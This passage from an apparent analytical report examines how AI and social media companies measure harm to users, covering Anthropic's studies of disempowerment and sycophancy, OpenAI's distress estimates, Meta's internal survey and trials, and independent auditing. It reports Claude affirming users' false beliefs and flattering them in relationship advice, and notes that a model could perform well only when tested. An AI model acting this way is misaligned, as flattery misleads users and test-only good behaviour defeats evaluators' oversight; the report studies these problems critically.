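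However, the results for regret and false beliefs follow partly from how the two were defined. Opus recorded a regretted action only if the user wrote in the conversation that she regretted something the AI had led her to do. A user who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of an adopted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would write. These rows therefore show that ratings reflect how people feel when they rate, but not that ratings detect harm once it happens. If a user gives a thumbs-up and regrets the action a month later, the thumbs-up stays in the data. The result for value judgments deserves the least weight, because the researchers never found a confirmed example to test that classifier on.

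The result for disempowerment potential is not circular in this way, but timing might explain some of it. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later. Flagged conversations became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them come from months when users gave higher ratings overall. Suppose half the ratings come from an early period with 76 percent thumbs-up and 2 percent of conversations flagged, and half from a later period with 83 percent and 6 percent. Even if users in each period rated flagged and ordinary conversations identically, the flagged ones would average 81.3 percent thumbs-up and the whole sample 79.5 percent. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic but do not describe a check by month, which Anthropic could easily run.

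Over that year, Anthropic's ratings improved by eight points while its classifiers flagged a growing share of the rated conversations, so a company watching only the ratings could have missed the increase in flags. Neither change necessarily caused the other. Claude probably got better at ordinary tasks, and the researchers suggest that people had fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of what they rated. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

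People who click a rating button are also a self-selected group, probably with more very good and very bad experiences than most. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less agreeable answer, and people who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may like chatbots more than other people do. Cheng and colleagues' randomized experiments, in which people rated flattering replies higher than critical ones, provide part of the missing comparison. They are better evidence that flattery causes higher ratings than the Anthropic study, which is better evidence that something similar happens in real use.

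### What the preference model rewards

If users like these conversations, using a preference model trained on human choices to train the next chatbot might make it produce more of them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Opus write 3,600 conversations that ended with, for example, a user asking the chatbot to confirm a doubtful claim or pleading to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. A preference model selected the highest-scoring reply from a set of up to 32, and Opus judged whether that reply supported disempowerment.

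Letting the preference model choose from more replies shows what it rewards. Suppose 40 percent of the replies to some prompt are disempowering. If the model's scores are unrelated to that quality, its top-scoring reply will be disempowering 40 percent of the time, whether it picks from 4 replies or 32. If it always scores disempowering replies below the others, it would pick one only when every reply was disempowering, which would happen 2.6 percent of the time with 4 replies and almost never with 32. If it always scores them above the others, it would pick one 87 percent of the time with 4 replies.

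Anthropic trains its standard preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Giving the model more replies to choose from did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. This is better than one might fear from the thumbs data, but Anthropic would need to reward something else to reduce these replies.

The test used artificial prompts that the researchers had picked to provoke bad replies, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary chats. The grader also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and it sometimes passed advice it would otherwise have failed only because the reply added something like "but you know best." Picking the best of 32 replies is also a much weaker form of optimization than a full round of training. Another company's preference model could behave differently, especially if the company rewards thumbs-up ratings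 directly, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update.

### How far to trust the classifiers

To validate the classifiers, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus's labels matched the person's exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. This agreement is respectable for such subjective categories, but it cannot establish how often very rare events occur.

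Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1,140 conversations, or 1 percent of the 110,233 that passed the first screen. If Opus wrongly rated 1 percent of those conversations "severe", every case could be a false alarm. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, since a classifier that makes no such mistake in 50 tries could still have a true error rate of up to about 6 percent. Most of Opus's known errors were off by one level, so it more likely rated some moderate cases as severe than rated harmless ones as severe. The first screen also missed cases, discarding about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate check. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

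The judge, Opus, was also a Claude model rating Claude's conversations. LLM judges tend to favor models from their own family, so Opus may have been too lenient, in which case the true rates are higher. Rerunning the study with another company's model as the judge would help show whether this happened.

The study's vivid descriptions, such as Claude answering "CONFIRMED" to elaborate claims of persecution, need more caution than its rates because a model wrote them to summarize groups of similar conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool is instructed to favor labels that clearly describe harmful behavior, so it may label mere agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The appendix recommends classifiers with fixed categories for estimating how common a problem is, and Sharma and colleagues used such classifiers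 for their main figures.

### Support and personal guidance

Anthropic had published a study with more positive findings in June 2025. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called it the company's first formal acknowledgment that people turn to Claude for emotional support. The researchers drew on about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April. In conversations about counseling, coaching, companionship and personal advice, a model compared the tone of each user's first three messages with the tone of their last three. Users typically ended slightly more positive than they began, although the most common result was no change.

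Anthropic's sentiment classifier measured only how people expressed themselves. According to its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), Anthropic instructed the model to ignore the subject matter entirely and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. Anthropic checked the classifier against film reviews and tweets, and it was right about 68 percent of the time on tweets with three possible answers. That may be accurate enough to track tone across millions of chats. But a person's tone can also improve because the chatbot has confirmed her worst suspicion about her husband. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a lift in mood during chats did not lead to better emotional health.

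Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined what Claude did rather than how users sounded. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic. It considered whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under pressure, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

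| Guidance conversations | Rated sycophantic |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |

Relationships made up 12 percent of these conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret, because a grader that checks for pushback may mark Claude down for giving a requested tarot reading, even if the user wanted only a prompt for reflection.

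The published figures also do not quite match. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of the others. Users pushed back in about 16 percent of guidance conversations, so the overall rate should be a little over 10 percent. The figures may simply come from different subsets of conversations, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

Anthropic used the findings to create artificial relationship dilemmas containing the kinds of pressure that had made Claude give in. It trained new models on these dilemmas, with another copy of Claude grading the answers, and then tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 gave in half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

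That is more useful than waiting for thumbs-down ratings that may never come. But Claude models graded both the training answers and the results, so some of the improvement could come from learning to give answers that Claude graders rate highly. The test also consisted of known failures by older models, which probably favors a newer one. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed, because the models also differed in other ways. It did not follow up with users to find out whether the advice had changed their minds or done them any good. It suggests interviewing people afterward, which would come much closer to measuring their welfare.

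### OpenAI's estimates of distress and reliance

OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how the chatbot should respond, then had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It used the guides to estimate how common these conversations are among real users and to test a new version of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult cases.

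| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad responses, automated test | Fall in bad responses, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 89% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 61% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 94% | 42% |

Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, of whom 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07 percent of users but in only 0.01 percent of messages, so a company could make the same problem look seven times smaller by reporting the share of messages instead of users. Rates based on OpenAI's weekly users also can't be compared directly with rates based on Anthropic's individual conversations.

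OpenAI acknowledges that these estimates are fragile. Its system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can be a large share of the people flagged. Suppose that 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that finds 80 percent of them flags 400 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 300 more. The company would then report 700 per million, or 0.07 percent, and over 40 percent of those people would be false alarms. The announcement gives no error rates for the real system, so readers cannot correct its estimates.

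In all three areas, the automated tests showed a larger improvement than the clinicians' assessments did. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the automated tests compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. Still, a company that published only the automated results would give a much more favorable impression, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both. The clinicians' assessments are also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

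Neither kind of test measured what happened to users, such as whether they called a friend or felt safer. A response counted as good if it complied with OpenAI's guidelines, which sensibly include encouraging contact with other people and refusing to affirm a delusion. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Some of the people who talk to it each week would be in crisis anyway, and estimating its effect would require comparing ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it.

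User preferences may be a poor guide to safety features of this kind. In later work on recognizing risks that emerge only over time, OpenAI tested responses written with and without "safety summaries" and found no meaningful preference between them in everyday chats. This suggests that the summaries don't annoy users in those chats. But a deployer that kept only the features users preferred would have no reason to keep the summaries, even though the test didn't measure their value in the rare conversations they are meant for.

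### Evidence that only the company can check

Anthropic's finding about thumbs-up ratings is some of the best evidence against relying on a company's own measures, but it also comes from one. Anthropic wrote the definitions, held the conversation data, ran the classifiers and decided to publish. The finding is more credible because Anthropic collects those ratings itself and had little to gain from showing that harmful conversations can receive higher ratings. But Anthropic markets itself on safety, so publishing such a study hurts it less than it would hurt other companies.

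Selective publication is a more serious concern than a distorted result in any one study. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain Anthropic and OpenAI release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-leads the AI Observatory, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. The criticism applies to both encouraging and alarming studies, because outsiders do not know what else the companies have measured.

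Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Sharma and colleagues' analysis on the original conversations, but the team published its classifier prompts, so another company could run them on its own logs. Outside researchers could run them on the AI Observatory's 24,521 conversations. If severe belief distortion were as common there as in Anthropic's data, they would find only about 19 cases, spread across 52 models. That would be enough to study some examples, but too few to compare companies or test whether users rate such conversations more highly.

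In spring 2026, Anthropic tried a partial solution by letting teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The teams were free to publish unwelcome findings. But Claude answered the questions, and the researchers saw only totals and summaries. Anthropic edited or removed some of these to protect its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading summaries. The Oxford team could not read the conversations to check this.

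The three teams studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. An outside team could use the same arrangement to compare the ratings of flagged and ordinary conversations month by month, without seeing anyone's chats.

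## User surveys and court records from social media companies

Lawsuits against social media companies have made public some internal studies that the companies chose not to publish. In 2021 Meta, which owns Instagram, measured bad experiences on the app in two ways. They looked rare by the measure it published and common by the one it kept to itself.

### What Meta publishes

Meta's public reports give *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that were of rule-breaking content. The company takes a random sample of views, and reviewers label what each viewer saw:

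prevalence = sampled views of rule-breaking content ÷ all sampled views

Counting views makes sense because a threat that a million people saw usually does more harm than one that nobody saw. Prevalence also includes content Meta failed to remove, which a count of deleted posts leaves out. Meta reported a prevalence of 0.05 to 0.06 percent for bullying and harassment on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021.

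Prevalence estimates depend on how reviewers apply the rules. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the rise to better training and workflows for its reviewers, which changed how they labeled the samples. The earlier figure was probably too low, and users were not necessarily seeing more nudity.

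The same report puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Most of that content was never in danger of removal, so the figure could be this low even if half of all removals were mistakes. For example, if users published 100,000 posts and Meta removed 180 of them, 90 by mistake, the mistaken removals would be 0.09 percent of all posts.

### What Instagram asked its users

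Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, Instagram surveyed a random sample of its users about 22 kinds of bad experience, from unwanted sexual advances to app crashes. Staff called the survey BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework they based it on. The results later became public in a court exhibit, Instagram (2024).

Each person answered questions about five of the 22 issues, which the software chose at random. For each issue, they could say it had happened to them in the past week, longer ago, or never. People who reported a recent problem also answered questions about where it had happened, how often, and what they had done about it. The most common reaction was to block or mute the account responsible, followed by closing Instagram.

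51.6 percent of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. The 22 issues included seeing too many ads and feeling that too few people saw one's posts, so this does not mean that Instagram had harmed half its users. The answers to individual questions are more informative.

Only the 67.5 percent of respondents who finished the survey gave their age, which may skew the results by age. People who reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions before giving their age, while people who reported none gave it right away. If the extra questions made more people quit, the rates for each age group are too low.

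Meta staff also used BEEF to test whether work on Instagram had made a difference that users noticed. They compared people using the normal app with a holdout group, which had not received some product teams' changes from the first half of the year. People with the normal app reported less disturbing violence and less trouble posting, but more concern about their data.

### Two results for the same app

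The exhibit gives weekly rates for bullying. Claims Journal (2026) reports a figure for unwanted sexual images from a deposition of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. That figure comes from a 2021 survey with the same question wording as BEEF. The figures for hate speech come from a complaint by 33 states, as quoted by Social Media Today, and are based on a related Meta survey called TRIPS.

| Problem | Meta's published prevalence | What users told Meta |
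|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 0.05–0.06% of views (2021) | 10.6% to 31.1% had witnessed it in the past week, depending on age |
| Nudity and sexual content | 0.09–0.11% of views (latest report) | Nearly 1 in 5 aged 13 to 15 had seen sexual images they didn't want to see (2021) |
| Hate speech | 0.10–0.11% of views | 19.3% of Instagram users had witnessed hate speech or discrimination |

Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 14.4 percent of boys and 8.6 percent of girls said they had been bullied in the past week.

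The two columns differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but both can be correct because prevalence is a share of views, the survey measures a share of people, and each person views many posts. If a fraction p of views break the rules, and these are spread at random, someone who views n posts has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one. The table uses p = 0.055 percent, the middle of Meta's range for bullying.

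| Posts viewed in a week | Chance of seeing rule-breaking bullying |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 42% |

So a prevalence that rounds to 0.1 percent is compatible with a large share of users seeing bullying every week. But real exposure is not spread evenly. If only a tenth of users received all the bullying, some of them would see a lot of it, but prevalence would be the same as if it were spread evenly. Meta could use its own logs to calculate and publish the share of users who saw rule-breaking content in a given week, which would be easier for a parent to interpret.

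The measures also differ in what they count. Reviewers decide whether a post broke Meta's rules, while survey respondents report unpleasant experiences even if no rule was broken. BEEF's question about bullying included being insulted, disrespected or left out, much of which the rules allow. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, gave the example of someone commenting "get back to the kitchen" on his teenage daughter's account. According to MLex (2026), he believed that people wrote such things because they did not violate policy.

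A sample of viewed posts would also miss some of the worst experiences. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6 percent said it had happened in private messages, and 93.8 percent said the sender was a stranger.

Prevalence is a reasonable way to judge how well Meta enforces its rules, but it is a poor guide to how many people have a bad time on Instagram. A company that uses prevalence to answer that question will give a misleading answer even if the figure is correct.

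### Meta's objections to the survey

Mosseri said in his deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that Meta does not share survey results "in general." Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the figure on sexual images came from a survey of users' experiences, not from a review of posts, according to Shepparton News.

Mosseri's objection is reasonable, because people misremember when things happened and can disagree about whether a joke was an insult. People who had been bullied may also have been more likely to respond. If 10 percent of users were targets and they were twice as likely as others to respond, the survey would put the share at 18 percent, which is a serious error. Even so, one user in ten would have been bullied that week, and nobody could have learned that from the published prevalence.

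Stone's description is accurate, but it is hardly an objection, since Instagram ran the survey to learn what a review of posts would miss. The slides list "policy-violating experiences" as only one cause of bad experiences. According to the slides, the survey was meant to track progress every half-year, and staff had scheduled a second round for December. In documents published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), Béjar called the survey program "very thorough and methodical." He helped create BEEF, so he is not a neutral judge, but the survey's random sampling and comparison with a holdout group support his assessment.

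As with a biased LLM judge, errors that stay constant have little effect on year-to-year comparisons. Mosseri's criticism is therefore a better reason to publish the results with their limitations than to keep them private.

### Prevalence measured by AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. Meta already measured prevalence itself, and the change will make the process more automated. A model can label far more views than people can, so the estimates could become more precise and cover more languages. It may also apply the rules more consistently than thousands of reviewers do.

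Meta is also using more advanced AI to enforce its rules, and a model that misses a harmful post when moderating will probably miss it when measuring. Suppose that without moderation, 1,000 of every million views would be of posts that break the rules. A model recognizes and blocks 900 of these, leaving 100. If Meta then measures prevalence with the same model, it will find none of the 100 and report zero. The more of these views the model misses, the further the reported prevalence falls below the true one.

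Meta did not say in its announcement whether the two tasks will share a model, or how many of the labels people will check. Reviewers could keep labeling a random sample of views without seeing the model's labels, which would reveal most such errors. Publishing the old and new estimates side by side for a few quarters would also help, since better reviewer training alone raised measured nudity by about half. User surveys don't have this problem, because someone who received an unwanted image can report it whether or not a model would have recognized it.

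### What the trials heard about the research

Several states took Meta to trial in 2026. They mainly alleged that the company knew from its own research that young people were having harmful experiences and did not tell the public. Tennessee's attorney general told jurors that the "warning never came," according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*.

Béjar, testifying for the states, told the Tennessee jury that Meta had prevented the key findings of a large internal study from being shared even with its own employees, and had never disclosed them to parents (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). The study he described appears to be BEEF. The slides show that staff had planned to start presenting the results to other teams on 4 October 2021, in one-to-one and small group meetings. Frances Haugen, who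 had leaked internal Meta research, testified before Congress the next day.

Natalie Troxel, a former user experience researcher at Facebook, said in video testimony played at a federal trial in Oakland, California, that after Haugen went public, the company threatened to share less with employees unless they stopped leaking. She understood the reason but thought it would be bad for research. Together with the slides, her account makes Béjar's more plausible, though it does not establish who restricted BEEF or why.

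On the day of Haugen's testimony, Béjar sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a long email about what he called a "critical gap" between how Meta approached harm and how users experienced it. He told the Oakland jury that Zuckerberg never replied. The email gave rates for 13- to 15-year-olds of 31.8 percent for being bullied, 39.4 percent for feeling worse after comparing themselves with others, and 24.4 percent for unwanted advances. These rates are well above BEEF's weekly rates, presumably because they include older experiences. Comparing them with prevalence therefore mixes different time periods, as well as measures of views with measures of people.

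Béjar also testified that pay and performance reviews for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long, according to *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026). If so, Meta's staff were in the position that Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled, with strong rewards for the part of their work that was easy to measure.

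Meta denied the allegations. In his opening statement, its lawyer argued that the company had been sensitive to the risks, had tried to address them and had not deceived anyone (Michigan Public, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). On cross-examination, Béjar agreed that Zuckerberg had given him the resources he needed to deal with risks to children. When asked about a single safety feature, Mosseri said that Instagram launches many and tries to improve them over time (Fortune, 2026).

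Meta also argues that it gains nothing from unhappy users. In Tennessee, the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits (Law360, *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). BEEF gives this argument some support. Of the issues it covered, contact from fake accounts was the least likely to discourage people from posting, yet 22.6 percent of those affected said it had stopped or somewhat discouraged them. But people who post less may not spend less time on the app, and the experiments on engagement ranking found that a feed can make people angrier without reducing how often they open the app.

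### What the courts decided

| Case | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | In March, a jury found 75,000 violations of state consumer law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million |
| Los Angeles, one young plaintiff | In March, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million |
| Tennessee | Settled in August |
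| Oakland, brought by California and other states | Settled in August, with no admission of wrongdoing |
| New Mexico, privacy and moderation on Facebook | In September, a jury found 26 willful falsehoods. In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion |

None of these courts ruled on whether prevalence or the survey was the better measure. According to Lee, in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the first New Mexico jury considered whether specific statements by Meta's executives had misled users and whether the company had failed to disclose what it knew, including how common content about teen suicide was. In August, the judge in that case ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis, ABC News reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

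The second New Mexico verdict is more directly about how Meta describes its moderation. The 26 falsehoods concerned hate speech and misinformation as well as privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. That verdict led to the $25 billion order, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The jury's finding does not imply that Meta miscalculated its prevalence figures. All the New Mexico decisions come from trial courts, so appeals could still change them.

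The Oakland settlement covers more than 50 states and territories and could cost Meta about $17 billion. It bans Meta from making misleading statements about how well its teen safety features work. An independent auditor will review much of what Meta has agreed to do, but not whether it obeys this ban (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

### TikTok's time limit

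Meta had asked users about their experiences but published a different measure. Kentucky accuses TikTok of choosing the wrong measure of success. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, which it said was meant to help them manage their time. Teenagers could easily bypass the limit or turn it off.

According to Kentucky's complaint, as described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok judged its screen-time limit for teenagers by three measures, none of which was a reduction in their screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage." In an experiment, the feature cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or 1.4 percent. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10 percent. Even a 10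 percent fall would have left the average at 98 minutes, far above the advertised limit.

An average can hide a benefit to a few people. If 3 percent of teenagers had cut their use by 50 minutes each and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by the same 1.5 minutes. Some teenagers may also have considered the prompt and reasonably decided to keep using the app. TikTok could have asked teenagers whether the feature helped them. Media coverage is not evidence of this, because a feature that barely affects anyone can still get good press.

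The complaint also quotes TikTok staff who called the company's content moderation metrics "largely misleading" because "these metrics do not account for the content that we miss." It alleges that TikTok failed to remove about 36 percent of the content that broke its rules by normalizing pedophilia, a share known as the "leakage" rate. Meta's published measure, prevalence, is better in this respect because, if measured properly, it includes missed content, which a count of removals leaves out.

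TikTok responded that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context." It also pointed to safeguards it had introduced voluntarily, including the default time limit. It gave no other figures for the limit's effect in that response. Still, the complaint presents one side's allegations about documents that the public has not seen in full.

### How litigation selects the evidence

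Court records are some of the best evidence of what a company measured, when, and who knew. Employees wrote the BEEF slides for colleagues and had no reason to make Instagram look worse than it was. The exhibit is also a nearly complete report, with question wording, sampling and caveats, so a reader can check what the figures mean. A single sentence from an internal chat, quoted in a complaint, deserves much less weight because the next message might have corrected it.

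Plaintiffs select documents that help them win. If a company has ten equally noisy studies of the same problem and a state presents only the most alarming, the jury will get an exaggerated picture, just as customers do when a company publishes only the most flattering. Defendants can introduce the other nine, but settlements often prevent this. Daily Journal reported that the Oakland trial ended while the states were still calling witnesses and Mosseri was partway through his testimony. So the public record of that trial contains little of Meta's defense.

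Accidents and confidentiality rules also affect what the public learns. *Lawsuit documents reveal what TikTok executives know about app’s effect on teenagers* (Allyn) reports that the passages about TikTok's time limit became public only because a reporter found that she could copy and paste the text behind Kentucky's redactions. A judge then sealed the complaint. Thirteen other attorneys general had taken part in the same investigation, and their redactions kept the text hidden.

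Companies that study their users are also more exposed in litigation than companies that don't. Meta's survey gave the states precise percentages to show a jury, while a company that never asked its users about bullying would have had no such document to hand over. The court records therefore don't show that Instagram was worse than apps whose owners did no comparable research. If executives decide that surveys are a legal risk, they may run fewer of them, leaving less evidence for future lawsuits.

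## Independent measurement, the evidence for it and the proposals

If companies respond to the Meta trials by running fewer surveys, somebody else will have to find out how their users are doing. *Third-party measurement* means measurement by a body that the deployer can neither control nor dismiss for an unwelcome result. Hiring an outsider is not enough, because a company can pick one that needs its business. The best evidence on whether independence changes what measurers report comes from factories in western India.

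### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires a private audit firm, which measures air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards. Auditors need recertification every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, the factory chose its auditor and could make payment depend on the result. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all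 the readings.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called *back-checks*.
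- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at factories under the old rules. The table compares the two sets of readings, using percentages derived from the paper's regression estimates.

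| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors' false reports tended to put pollution just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 percent of factories as within the limit, including 73 percent just below it. The back-checks found 59 percent above the limit. A reading slightly under the limit was probably the safest to invent, since a very low one might have drawn the regulator's attention.

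The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both sets of rules in the same year reported higher pollution at the factories that did not choose and pay them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Factories that expected an honest report had good reason to clean up, because the regulator had real power over them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them, and it reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

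The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned, and without random assignment, auditors could still attract clients by being lenient. The new fee was also nearly twice the old price, so some auditors may have reported more accurate readings because they could afford to take them.

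### From factories to chatbots

A consultant hired by a software vendor to certify its resolution rate is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the old rules, because the vendor can hire someone else next year if the consultant finds too many false resolutions. The experiment is a good reason to distrust such a certificate, even if the consultant belongs to a separate company and has professional standards to uphold. It also suggests that having a second body repeat a random fifth of the work would be a fairly cheap remedy.

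The comparison with pollution has limits, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Pollution has agreed instruments and a legal limit, so two competent technicians at the same chimney should get similar readings. But two people who ask a hotel guest whether a chatbot served her well may get different answers, and no law sets a minimum resolution rate for chatbots.

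The new rules also fixed the problem of auditors lying about something they knew how to measure. Many of the misleading numbers that deployers publish, however, are honestly calculated but measure the wrong quantity. An independent auditor could not have turned Meta's prevalence figures into a count of teenagers who had a bad week, and paying GAUGE's human panel from a central fund would not have shown the panel which tasks had failed.

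The effect on reporting should therefore carry over to AI more easily than the effect on pollution. A deployer whose bot gets a bad independent score loses nothing unless its customers, clients or regulator act on it, and many support bots have no regulator monitoring them.

Factories in both groups also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day. An AI company could even more easily do well only when tested if the outsider tests a special copy of the model while the public uses another. The back-checks in Gujarat were unannounced, and tests of chatbots should be too.

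### Independent measurements that went wrong

Academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 US election project, which produced the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments, got better terms than most outside researchers get, although Meta employees handled the raw data. Another study from the project still led to a serious dispute.

In that study, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook users from the normal feed to a chronological one for three months. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, which could easily be read as evidence that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. In a 2024 letter to the journal, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes had reduced misinformation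 in the normal feed, which was the experiment's control group.

Bagchi and colleagues criticized the comparison, not the arithmetic. The experiment compared a chronological feed with the ranking Meta used in those unusual weeks, and the difference may not be the same for the ranking people usually get. Meta had publicly announced some of the emergency measures, but it controlled the system the academics were studying and knew far more about it than they did. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, considered the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

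Any company that takes part in such a study could partly fix this problem with little effort by providing a dated list of every change to the product during the experiment. The researchers could publish the list with their results.

Outside measurement can also fail when the companies being measured choose which results count. Chatbot Arena publicly ranks AI models by people's votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these choices into a score for each model. The rankings are not peer reviewed, but the votes come from people and no AI company owns the site, so it looks like a good check on companies' own claims.

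*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that should win a model about 64 percent of its comparisons under the usual formula for such rankings. The researchers then submitted several versions of their own to the real site and found gains even when the models were identical or nearly so.

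A deployer can do this with any independent test that lets participants withdraw. It is like publishing the best of ten internal satisfaction measures, except that the result carries an outsider's name. The site's operators disputed parts of the criticism, but a simple rule would remove most of the problem by requiring companies to register a model before testing it and the site to publish every score.

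Arena votes also have the same weakness as thumbs data, since people pick the answer they like when they read it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may overfit models to the formats and subjects popular with the site's visitors. A model could climb the ranking by getting better at what those visitors tend to ask, without getting better at helping a hotel guest with her bill.

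The same paper discusses the risks of evaluators that hide their questions or other parts of their method. Secrecy keeps companies from training their models on the questions, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the questions are good or whether the evaluator has favored a paying client. An evaluator could publish each set of questions after replacing it and let a second evaluator inspect the current set in confidence, much like a back-check.

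### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some AI developers have recently given outsiders much more access. The most informative case concerns *misalignment*, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It shows how much an outsider's conclusions can depend on access, though it isn't about how well a chatbot serves its users.

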